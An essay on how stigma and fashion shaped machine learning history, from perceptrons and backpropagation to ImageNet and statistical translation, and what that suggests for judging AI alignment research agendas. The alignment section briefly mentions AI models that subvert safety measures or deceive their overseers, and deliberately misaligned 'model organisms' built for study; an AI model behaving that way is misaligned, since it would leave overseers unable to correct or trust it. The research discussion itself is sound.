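# Stigma, Fashion and Neglected Ideas in Machine Learning: What They Teach About Judging Alignment Research

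## Research taste and why alignment depends on it

Research taste is judgement about which problems and approaches are worth pursuing, before results can settle the question. Scientists in every field rely on it because nobody can try everything. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, researchers' collective taste has a mixed record. They have scorned ideas that later worked and rushed to adopt methods they later dropped.

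That record interests people who work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their designers or users intend. Alignment researchers must choose among rival approaches with little direct proof that any of them will succeed. Some back approaches that most of their colleagues think hopeless, and they may be tempted to cite scorned ideas that later succeeded. Whether the history supports them depends on how often scorned ideas succeed and whether anyone could have told in advance which ones would.

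### Why taste is slow to learn

Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, defines taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define it more broadly, to include designing experiments and interpreting their results. The broader definition is useful because researchers get feedback on these skills at very different speeds. Experiments often produce results within hours or days, so a researcher who designs bad ones soon finds out, but a bad choice of problem can go unnoticed for much longer.

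Olah thinks this delay is the main reason taste is hard to acquire. A real test of an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year. At four a year, that is forty in ten years, spread over changing topics. A researcher may also think of tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try. Olah suggests getting faster but lower-quality feedback by asking a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, or by watching what happens when somebody else publishes an idea the researcher once had.

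Researchers who learn from a mentor's ratings pick up the mentor's taste, which may be wrong. Olah recognizes this danger and advises researchers to ask where their own community's taste has been wrong in the last few years. John Schulman's advice in *How to do research* has the same problem. He says researchers develop taste in problems by watching which ideas prosper and which ones people forget. If a field forgets a good idea, everyone who learns taste this way learns to avoid it.

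Research taste seems much easier to measure when feedback is quick. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems. Participants only proposed experiments and read the reports, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Each participant had 40 hours on one specialised chip. The best human attempt took 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the problems in advance and chose ones with easy checks and fast results, so they did not test how well participants choose problems, which is the part of taste at issue in alignment.

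### Neural networks, training and benchmarks

A neural network is a program built from many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds its output to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image network, where the first layers may respond to edges and basic shapes and the deeper ones to faces or whole objects. Programmers do not write these features in. "Deep learning" means using networks with many layers, and most of today's leading AI systems are based on it.

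Training sets a network's weights. An algorithm runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this for a huge number of examples. Developers of current language models first train on billions or trillions of pieces of content, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. They then refine the result, for example with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. All this makes it hard to judge a method by an early failure. A network may perform badly because the idea behind it is poor, or because its builders had too few examples, too slow a computer or an unsuitable training algorithm.

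A benchmark is a public test on which researchers compare their models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components: a problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a measure of performance, and a public ranking. In the MNIST benchmark, for instance, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image, and the measure is the share of correct answers. Current methods reach about 99.87%. The practice owes much to DARPA, the American military research agency. After years in which AI researchers promised far more than they delivered, DARPA wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress, and in the late 1980s it adopted shared tests on data kept out of training.

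The score supports only a narrow conclusion. It is the average error on the evaluation examples, and it estimates the error on new examples from the same source, provided that there are enough evaluation examples, that they were drawn independently from that source, and that they played no part in building the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that any larger claim, such as that a model is good at recognising images in general, needs further assumptions.

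Even so, benchmarks have helped settle many arguments. Moritz Hardt reports in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that exact scores seldom carry over from one set of images to another, but rankings do. When researchers retrained the main model designs from the era of ImageNet, a large image benchmark, on a deliberately different and noisier set of images, the designs ranked in the same order. So a researcher whose unpopular method got the winning score had good evidence for it. Hardt thinks rankings of today's language models are less stable, partly because nobody controls their training data.

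### What alignment researchers cannot observe

Alignment researchers organise their work into agendas, each with a shared problem, a method and an account of how the work would help. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists these agendas along with their critics, funders and approximate staff numbers. It estimates that unlearning, which aims to erase dangerous knowledge from a model after training, has between 10 and 50 full-time workers, and that what it calls iterative alignment, which nudges models toward good behaviour by correcting their outputs, has more than 500. The case for iterative alignment depends on several assumptions about future systems, including that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment and that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Researchers in another agenda, control, start by assuming that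 models are already trying to subvert safety measures, and look for ways to get useful work from them anyway.

Which of these assumptions is right depends on systems that do not exist yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is very worried about later ones. Hubinger argues that people can still read what a current model did and see whether it misbehaved. They may not be able to do this with a system smarter than its overseers, and would then have no true answers from which to correct their methods. To study such cases early, Hubinger mainly suggests building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately misalign in a known way to check whether a remedy works.

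Model organisms are stand-ins, like almost everything else alignment researchers can measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, point out that nobody can safely place an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead test honesty, inspect a model's internal workings or experiment on weaker models, then judge how much the results imply about the system they care about. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, researchers may measure something very well without checking the assumption that links the measurement to their conclusion.

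Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. They think some fuzzy tasks, including choosing between research directions, are especially hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Physicists eventually abandoned it after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. That mistake lasted decades without serious harm, but alignment researchers who are wrong about a very capable system might learn of their mistake only after the system is in use.

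This argument applies more strongly to some kinds of alignment research than to others. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates research that aims to improve a metric, research that resembles ordinary experimental science, and conceptual research, where people can only think and argue. Much alignment work is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating it. Conceptual work includes theories of how AI systems could go wrong and overall strategies for preventing it. People have a weak record of evaluating this kind of work, and their disagreements about it persist for a very long time. Choosing a research agenda seems to merit the same caution, since the choice usually depends on conceptual claims even when the daily work is experimental.

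### Direct evaluation and eigen-evaluation

In *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, Ruby (2024) names two ways of judging research. Direct evaluation means seeing whether the research achieves its goal, such as whether the aeroplane flies or the drug cures the patient. When that is impossible, a field falls back on eigen-evaluation, in which research counts as good if good researchers think so, and good researchers are those whose work other good researchers rate highly.

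The definition is circular, but it can still give definite answers. Suppose everyone starts with equal standing. In each round, a researcher's new standing is the sum of the ratings the others give them, each multiplied by the standing of the person who gives it. After many rounds, the relative standings usually stop changing, and another round only multiplies every standing by the same factor. Mathematicians call such a set of numbers an eigenvector, hence the name. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages on the same principle, giving more weight to links from important pages.

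Praise can raise researchers' standing whether or not they are right. Suppose ten researchers split into a camp of six and a camp of four, and in each round everyone gives one point to each member of their own camp, themselves included, and none to the other camp. After one round, a member of the larger camp has 1.5 times the standing of a member of the smaller one. If later points are weighted by the giver's standing, the ratio is about 7.6 after five rounds, though neither camp has produced a result. PageRank avoids this outcome because each page must divide a single vote among its links, a limit that human praise doesn't have.

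Ruby suggests that eigen-evaluation may be the best system available when direct feedback is missing. It works less well the more people defer to whoever is already popular instead of contributing their own judgements. It also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. An unknown inventor could prove a theory of flight by flying, but a newcomer with a strange alignment idea must persuade people whose reputations may depend on other ideas.

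In the comments on the post, one reader objected that Ruby had left out a third way, which was to give reasons for thinking that the research will help and then argue about which reasons make sense. Ruby replied that eigen-evaluation consisted of this. The reader answered that if a group of people multiply 67 by 23 in their heads, they will come to agree without relying on anyone's reputation, and anyone who doubts the answer can ask for the working. Ruby partly conceded the point but doubted that the example extended to anything like alignment research. The reader thought it was the central example of what would work in alignment research, and considered reliance on reputation a failure.

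The objector is right that argument differs from deference, since a flaw in a proof remains a flaw whoever points it out. But it is unclear how much argument can achieve in alignment. Carlsmith has doubts about conceptual disputes, and there is also evidence that experienced safety researchers often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked such researchers to compare research proposals. They agreed little more often than chance, except on judgements that they had discussed with a colleague and then held with strong confidence. Argument is a real third option, but a weak one at present, and people often rely on reputation where argument doesn't settle the question.

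Attempts to teach taste to AI systems run into the same problem. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) says research taste might become a bottleneck because nobody knows how to evaluate it reliably, but he thinks targeted training data could probably help. Somebody must then decide which examples show good taste. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations, which it treats as feedback from the community. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) cites earlier studies of science to warn that citation counts reflect visibility, prestige and networks more than quality. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare AI proposals with papers that human researchers later published. They acknowledge that a proposal with no human counterpart could be a good idea that everyone missed, and had experts review such proposals blind.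 The experts rated them lowest, which is some evidence against the proposals, though it again relies on expert opinion.

### The four cases a judge faces

Someone deciding whether to join or fund an agenda can see roughly how popular it is. They need to find out whether it is good, meaning that it would work for its purpose. Popularity and merit can combine in four ways.

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
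| **Popular** | The field is right. One more researcher may add little, because many are already at work. | The field is wasting effort, and dissenters may pay for saying so. |
| **Unpopular** | The field is missing something. One more researcher may add a great deal. | The field is right to stay away. A contrarian who joins loses years. |

Fashion and stigma can both lead researchers to misjudge an idea. A research direction is fashionable when it is more popular than the evidence for it explains. An idea is stigmatised when working on it harms a researcher's reputation, however good the work is. Neither proves anything about merit, since a fashionable idea may be sound and a stigmatised one may deserve its obscurity.

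The column is harder to establish than the row, partly because it depends on when one asks. An idea may fail because it lacks a complement, which is something outside the idea, such as data, hardware or a training method, that it needs to show its worth. A dead end would not reach its goal even with more effort, time or resources. In the years before the complement arrives, an idea that lacks one can look exactly like a dead end.

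Unpopular ideas that turn out to be good are also much more likely to be recorded than those that turn out to be bad. Olah's post includes a remark by the machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy, who attributed most errors in his own research to heeding the criticism of respected mentors, and most of his good work to ideas that everybody had at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias. Suppose that a field ignores a hundred ideas, five of which would have worked, and that historians later write about only those five. Their readers will see only ignored ideas that were vindicated, even though the base rate, the share of all ignored ideas that turn out to be good, is one in twenty.

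### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Case histories from machine learning can show how a good idea came to be ignored, what changed when it worked, and how a popular idea lost its followers. They cannot show how often neglected ideas turn out to be good unless someone also collects the failures. Publication data cover far more ideas and can show how often neglected papers find readers late, but they measure attention rather than merit. Experiments on expert judgement test whether experienced people can identify good work before the outcome is known, and whether they agree with one another.

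Mathematical models can help us work out whether sensible people can all end up on the wrong approach by learning from each other's choices, and how a field should divide its effort when it does not know which approach is right. Surveys, testimony and funding records can show whether researchers are penalised for unpopular work, and which ones. The alignment field's own record is short, and few of its agendas have had a decisive test, but it can show whether agendas have already fallen out of favour and come back, and why. If we record dead ends as well as successes, we can check whether any supposed sign of a neglected good idea was also present in the dead ends.

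## Neural networks: abandoned twice, then vindicated

People who defend unpopular ideas in AI often cite neural networks. Most American researchers working on them gave up during the 1960s. Interest returned in the 1980s, then faded again from about 1995 until 2012. Work stalled in the 1960s because the leading American groups did not know how to train a network with more than one adjustable layer. By the 1990s researchers had a training method, but they lacked the data and computing power to show what large networks could do with it.

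### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, announced the perceptron in 1958 with his sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research. One newspaper headline called it a Frankenstein monster. Mikel Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes a more modest machine. The Mark 1 had a "retina" of 400 light sensors, which fed 512 "association units", which fed eight output units. Training changed only the connections to the output units, so engineers now call the Mark 1 a single-layer network.

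An output unit gives 1 if the weighted total of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Rosenblatt's learning rule changes the weights only after a mistake. If the unit wrongly gave 0, the rule raises the weight on every input that was 1, and if it wrongly gave 1, the rule lowers those weights. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The total is 0.3, so the unit gives 0. If the right answer was 1, a step of 0.2 changes the weights to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The total for the same inputs is now 0.7, so the unit gives 1.

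Rosenblatt claimed, correctly, that if any setting of the weights performs the task, this rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. For some very simple tasks, however, no such setting exists. The standard example is "exclusive or", or XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. Each case then places a condition on them:

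| Inputs | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the last row.

Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and has a weight of −2 to the output unit. Each input also has a direct weight of 1 to the output, whose threshold is 0.5. One active input then gives a total of 1, which turns the output on, while two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which leaves it off.

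Specialists knew this years before the famous 1969 critique. Olazaran found a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used XOR to show the limits of single-layer networks. Hawkins added that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but nobody had a general way to train the intermediate layers. Rosenblatt listed the same problem among fifteen open ones in his 1962 book.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

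Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They thought a perceptron was interesting only if each association unit computed something simple, such as a feature of a small part of the picture, and the output unit combined the results. They defined a perceptron's "order" as the largest number of retina points connected to any one association unit, and asked how high the order must be for a given task.

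Minsky and Papert proved that computing parity (whether the number of active points is odd or even, which is XOR when there are two points) requires at least one unit that takes input from the entire retina. They also proved that the order required to compute connectedness (whether a figure is all in one piece) grows without limit as the retina grows. On a 100 by 100 grid, some units would need input from many hundreds of points. Minsky and Papert pointed out that short programs on ordinary computers solve both problems easily.

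A simpler version of their connectedness proof, for units that each take input from only a small circle, resembles the XOR argument. It uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends. The first is in two pieces. Altering either end joins them, but altering both leaves the figure in two pieces again. No unit's circle covers both ends, so the effects of the two alterations on the perceptron's total add together. Let S be the amount by which the first figure's total exceeds the threshold, and let a and b be the changes in the total from altering the left and right ends. The first figure is not connected, so S must be zero or less. The second and third are connected, so S + a and S + b must both be positive. Then b is positive, and so is S + a + b. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected.

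These theorems concern networks with one adjustable layer. For networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a model of human perception does not need to either. This was a fair point about parity but less convincing about connectedness, because Rosenblatt himself had listed separating a figure from its background among the most baffling obstacles to progress. Block's better argument was that Minsky and Papert had judged the single-layer machine as a finished design, though perceptron researchers had always regarded it as a first step.

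### The official history and the earlier decline

Minsky and Papert proved correct theorems about neural networks, but people drew false conclusions from them. The textbook chapter *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* separates the two and estimates that the confusion delayed progress by more than a decade. The familiar version of the story misses this distinction, saying only that Minsky and Papert proved that neural networks could not compute XOR and that researchers therefore dropped them.

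Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this official reading resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. The belief that networks had failed helped justify symbolic AI's standing and its claim on resources. In 1976, for instance, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its founders, counted the lack of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. After networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the history again.

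Money was openly part of the dispute. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 network researchers were seeking funds for bigger machines although the work seemed to be going nowhere, and that he and Papert then set out to establish what the machines could do. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admits to "some hostility" and to wanting to stop what he saw as a waste of funds and effort. He also says the field wrongly took the book as proof that neural networks were bad in general, when more than half of it reported things perceptrons could do. Minsky was less apologetic in an interview published in 1981, before the revival, when he said that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book put a stop to them.

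The dates do not support so large a role for the book. Yuxi Liu's *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (2024) collects evidence that the decline began earlier. When Nils Nilsson interviewed for a job at the Stanford Research Institute in 1961, a researcher there warned him that work on neural networks was premature and could damage his reputation. Michael Arbib, who worked on networks at the time, recalled that funding priorities and fashion in computer science departments had moved toward symbolic methods before the book came out. Liu also notes that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks could compute XOR and any other function of its kind, and that Minsky's own 1954 doctoral thesis contained many networks designed for particular functions.

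The main neural network groups had dispersed by 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University turned to adaptive antennas in about 1965. Echo cancellers and modems later used its learning rule, which resembled Rosenblatt's. The SRI group ran out of money for its network machine, hired one of Minsky's students to teach it the programming language of symbolic AI, and won funds from ARPA (now DARPA) for a mobile robot named Shakey. Rosenblatt kept going, but an official of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that its grants were around $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. The official thought Rosenblatt never attracted that much money because he did not promise large practical benefits.

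Still, Minsky's criticism may have contributed to the decline, even though the decline began before the book appeared. He had been arguing against perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s, and Olazaran thinks these arguments had already done much harm by 1965.

Olazaran's further claim, that nothing in the criticism was intrinsically more compelling than the defence, is harder to accept. He belongs to a school of sociology which holds that one side's technical superiority cannot explain why a controversy ends, because the controversy decides which side is superior. This is a premise of his method, and his own interviews give reason to doubt it. Widrow told him that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several layers. Charles Rosen, who led the work at SRI, called this the most critical problem and said that everybody was aware of it. In Discover's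 *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, Nilsson also gives it as the main reason for the decline. Although these researchers had strong motives to blame Minsky, they mostly blamed their failure to solve this problem.

### Backpropagation

Hidden units are difficult to train because, when the network makes a mistake, the trainer knows what the output should have been but not what each hidden unit should have done. Backpropagation works this out with the chain rule of calculus.

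It needs units that respond smoothly. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a tiny change in a weight usually changes nothing, and the trainer cannot tell which direction would help. Replace the jump with an S-shaped curve and every small change has some effect. Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output y, where the desired output is t and the error is ½(y − t)². Training on one example then has four steps:

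1. Run the example forward and record the output of every unit.
2. Work out how the error would respond to a slightly larger total at the output unit. This is δ = (y − t) × y(1 − y), where y(1 − y) is the slope of the S-shaped curve.
3. Pass δ back to each hidden unit. If a hidden unit has output h and feeds the output unit through a weight v, its own δ is the output unit's δ × v × h(1 − h).
4. Adjust every weight by subtracting a small step size × the δ of the unit it leads to × the signal it carries.

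If y is 0.6 and should be 1, the output unit's δ is −0.4 × 0.24 = −0.096. A hidden unit with output 0.5 and v = 2 then gets a δ of −0.096 × 2 × 0.25 = −0.048. The minus sign means that a larger total at this unit would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.5, a weight that carries a signal of 1 into the unit therefore rises by 0.024. In a deeper network, the third step repeats layer by layer back toward the input. The whole calculation takes only a few times as much computation as running the network forward, however many weights the network has.

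The mathematics is elementary, but the idea met resistance. Paul Werbos worked it out for his Harvard doctoral thesis in the early 1970s. According to recollections gathered by Liu, his committee first asked for theorems, then called a simplified version too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. Minsky declined to help because biologists held that a neuron either fires or doesn't, and he thought nobody would believe two outsiders who proposed neurons with smooth outputs. Werbos lost his funding for a time and did not publish the method until 1982.

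Enthusiasts had doubts too. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the few people who had stayed with neural networks through the 1970s, resisted backpropagation for about three years. He preferred the Boltzmann machine, a design with a neater probabilistic interpretation. He argued that hidden units which start out identical would receive identical corrections and never learn to do different jobs, although random starting weights prevent this. He also expected training to get stuck in a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves even though better ones exist. He tried backpropagation when Boltzmann machines disappointed him. On his first test the hidden weights looked wrong to him, and he concluded that the method was not much good before noticing that the error was zero.

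David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on backpropagation in 1986. They did not discover the basic idea, but they made it popular, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Their circle reported a small network that learned XOR after 2,232 training cycles. Papert asked whether one should be more impressed that it had learned or that it had learned so laboriously. His question was reasonable, but the experiment had already shown that a network with a hidden layer could learn a task that no single-layer network can do. Minsky and Papert had thought that a "powerful convergence theorem" might rescue multilayer networks. Backpropagation did not guarantee finding the best weights, but people adopted it because it worked.

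By the mid-1990s Yann LeCun, a former postdoctoral researcher with Hinton, had built networks that banks used to read handwritten cheques. At one point his system read more than a tenth of all the cheques deposited in the United States.

### Why kernel methods looked better

LeCun and others then tried larger and more complicated images, with poor results. Meanwhile many researchers were moving to kernel methods, of which the support vector machine was the best known. XOR shows how these methods work. Give each example a third number, the product of its two inputs, and the rule "x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is greater than 0.5" gives all four right answers. A flat plane now separates the cases in three dimensions, though no straight line could in the original two. A kernel method does this on a much larger scale. It uses a formula, the kernel, to compare two examples as if each had a very long list of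 such extra features, without computing those features. A support vector machine then chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

The extra product does the same job as the earlier hidden unit, with the same weight of −2. But a neural network has to learn its hidden features, while the user of a support vector machine fixes them in advance by choosing a kernel. With the features fixed, training becomes a convex problem. Its error surface is shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that reaches a low point has found the best solution. Two researchers with the same data and settings will get the same answer, whereas two neural networks may reach different solutions because they started with different random weights. Theorists could also use the width of the gap to derive limits on a support vector machine's error on new examples. A careful scientist could prefer support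 vector machines for these reasons, without any prejudice against networks.

The results also favoured alternatives to neural networks. In interview extracts in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, Hinton says that in the 1990s other methods were easier for a novice to apply and worked as well or better on many problems. LeCun recalls that image datasets then had only a few thousand training examples. Neural networks learned these perfectly but did badly on new images, a failure called overfitting, and scored far below conventional vision systems. His group nearly closed the gap with methods such as first training on unlabelled data, a step researchers mostly dropped once they had more data and faster computers.

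In the same collection, Yoshua Bengio says that in the late 1990s and early 2000s he had to twist his students' arms to get them to work on neural networks, because they feared that reviewers would reject their papers. He says this happened "quite a bit", and that reviewers gave reasons such as that people didn't do neural nets anymore. A reviewer who gives that reason has judged the topic rather than the paper. But Bengio doesn't say how many papers were rejected, and these extracts don't include the reviewers' side.

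One funder, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), kept supporting neural network research. It had offered Hinton a fellowship in 1987, which he says was part of the reason he moved to Canada. Do (2025) reports in *Reach 2025* that CIFAR launched the programme now called Learning in Machines & Brains in 2004, and that its members came to include Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Bengio credits CIFAR with promoting the new wave of deep learning.

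### ImageNet and AlexNet

The data came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton who was hardly thinking about neural networks. In 2007 she began to assemble ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs far larger than any before it. A mentor told her she had taken the idea way too far. She first planned to employ students, but calculated that the labelling would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut this to two years. The finished set had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, and three people had checked each image. When Li presented it at a conference in 2009, the organisers gave her a poster rather than a talk.

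Li then set up an annual contest with 1.4 million of the images and 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the second winner barely improved on the first. She began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network, later named AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The right label was among its five best guesses for about 85% of the test images, about ten percentage points better than the 2011 winner. AlexNet was similar in design to a network LeCun described in 1998, but it had eight layers instead of seven and 60 million adjustable weights instead of 60,000. Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics chips made for video games, hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor would have allowed. Nvidia, which made the chips, had opened them to other kinds of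 program in 2006, to Wall Street's dismay. Some researchers use the term "hardware lottery" for the way an idea's success can depend on the machines available.

### How much of each rejection was reasonable

Researchers who left neural networks in about 1966 had good reasons. Three capable groups had spent years trying to train hidden layers and failed, and Widrow's group could use the same learning rule outside neural networks with immediate success. The view that multilayer networks would never learn had much weaker support. It rested on an intuition, stated as one, and few people remained to test it.

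Anyone who had the algorithm could have run a test with little computation. The XOR network that took 2,232 cycles needed perhaps a million arithmetic operations, which a large computer of 1970 could finish in seconds. So hardware does not explain why the question stayed closed until the 1980s, though it may well explain why useful networks took longer. Liu asks what Rosenblatt and Widrow could have built in the 1970s even with backpropagation, and concludes that its absence was a personal tragedy for them but hardly one for the field. This argument fits Liu's openly held view that computing power decides most things in AI, but it also has support from AlexNet's dependence on modern chips.

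It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to stigma. The warning to Nilsson in 1961 is a clear example of stigma. Werbos's troubles are a less clear example, because a committee can fail to see an idea's value without despising the subject. Hinton, who had no contempt for neural networks, also dismissed backpropagation for years, for technical reasons that turned out to matter little.

In the second period the scientific case for the majority was stronger. Hinton's and LeCun's own statements imply that a support vector machine was the right choice for a few thousand images in 2000. One reader of the Understanding AI article argued that conventional wisdom had been correct, because AlexNet's components worked only in combination. But people lacked evidence about how networks would perform with a thousand times more data, and few thought to look for it. Li recalls that people "did not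 believe in data" before ImageNet.

AlexNet came three years after ImageNet, so prejudice against neural networks cannot have delayed that result for long once the images were available. The prejudice probably did its harm earlier, by steering students to other subjects and keeping papers from being published. Even a reviewer who rightly thought support vector machines were ahead had no good reason to reject sound work on an alternative, because a field can put most of its effort into the leading method and still let a few people publish on another.

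The dissenters were also less precisely right than their reputation suggests, and their general direction was a better guide than their particular methods. Rosenblatt was right that machines could learn to recognise patterns by adjusting connections, but his learning rule could not train the networks that eventually did it well. Hinton was right about neural networks but, by his own account, backed the wrong kind for several years.

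Most of the evidence about the second period comes from the people who won. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Do's article appeared in a publication of CIFAR, which backed them and has an obvious interest in showing that it was right to. In it Hinton recalls that everybody said neural networks were the wrong approach and that "we were right". He advises researchers to keep a belief until they understand why it is wrong. A researcher could follow this advice for a whole career on a dead end, and an institute would have little reason to publish an interview about it. Olazaran showed how the winners of the 1960s dispute turned a limited mathematical result into a general refutation of neural networks. Papert, one of the villains in the story told after neural networks revived, compared that story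 to Snow White, with himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill her.

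## Other machine learning ideas that waited for data, hardware or scale

Neural networks had to wait for a training algorithm, and later for large datasets and fast chips. Other machine learning ideas also had long waits, though not always for the same things. Statistical translation needed faster computers and more text. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, mainly needed a better training method. The claim that neural networks keep improving as they grow was hard to test until somebody paid to train a very large one.

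### Statistical machine translation

In the 1980s most machine translation researchers wrote rules, with linguists describing the grammar of each language and how to convert one into the other. A group at IBM came to translation from speech recognition, which it had treated as a probability problem. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalls after-lunch walks on which he and his colleague Robert Mercer looked for other uses for their methods. They thought of translation and the stock market, and began work on translation in 1987.

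To translate a French sentence F, the IBM system looks for the English sentence E that maximizes P(E) × P(F|E). P(E) is the probability of E as a piece of English, and P(F|E) is the probability that a translator given E would produce F. By Bayes' theorem, this E is also the most probable English sentence given F. The product can be useful even when both factors are estimated quite poorly. *Statistical Machine Translation* (Al-Onaizan, Curin and colleagues, 1999) gives an example. A weak model of English may accept "TV appeared on Jon", and a weak translation model may accept "Jon appeared in TV", but both accept "Jon appeared on TV".

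Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, took their examples from the Canadian parliament, which keeps its proceedings in English and French. They started with a vocabulary of 9,000 words in each language and assumed that every French word was an equally likely translation of every English one. Their program repeated two steps. It used the current probabilities to weigh the possible ways of matching up the words in each pair of sentences, and then counted the weighted matches to get new probabilities. Pairs of words that regularly occurred in corresponding sentences gained probability in each round. The program eventually gave *le* a probability of 0.61 as a translation of "the". It gave *bravo* 0.992 as a translation of "hear", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

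Warren Weaver had proposed the general idea of statistical translation in 1949, but researchers soon dropped it. When the IBM group submitted a paper to COLING, a leading computational linguistics conference, a referee wrote in March 1988 that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that everyone had recognised the approach as mistaken by 1950.

Jelinek calls this a rejection, but the conference published the paper in its proceedings as *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988). Way, in *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation*, praises the programme chair, Eva Hajičová, and her advisers for accepting it anyway. Way also collected memories of a talk that Peter Brown, the first author, gave at another conference that year. Pierre Isabelle remembered people shaking their heads and grunting in disbelief, though nobody had understood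 the talk well enough to ask a technical question. Walter Daelemans recalled that some researchers laughed the method off as a rehash of word-by-word translation. He thought this was probably fair at the time.

A referee could have made better objections. The IBM group itself called one of its 1988 papers "somewhat speculative" and left the full mathematics for later. Its results were still modest in 1990. On 73 test sentences, with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, its system produced an acceptable translation 48% of the time and matched the official one 5% of the time. But the referee relied on a verdict from 1950. Brown and colleagues answered that verdict by arguing that critics had blamed Weaver's theory when the real obstacles were slow computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. Computers had since become about 100,000 times faster. In 1993 Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues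 compared the best machines of Weaver's day to a digital watch in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*.

The method took a long time to become dominant. Wilks (1993), in *Developments in MT Research in the US*, conceded that it had done better than many sceptics expected but said it had not equalled SYSTRAN, a long-established rule-based system. In 1999 Al-Onaizan and colleagues still described the method as very much a minority approach. They blamed unfamiliar mathematics and, above all, the lack of shared software and data. They wrote a free toolkit at a six-week summer workshop and, late in the workshop, built a Chinese–English translator in one day.

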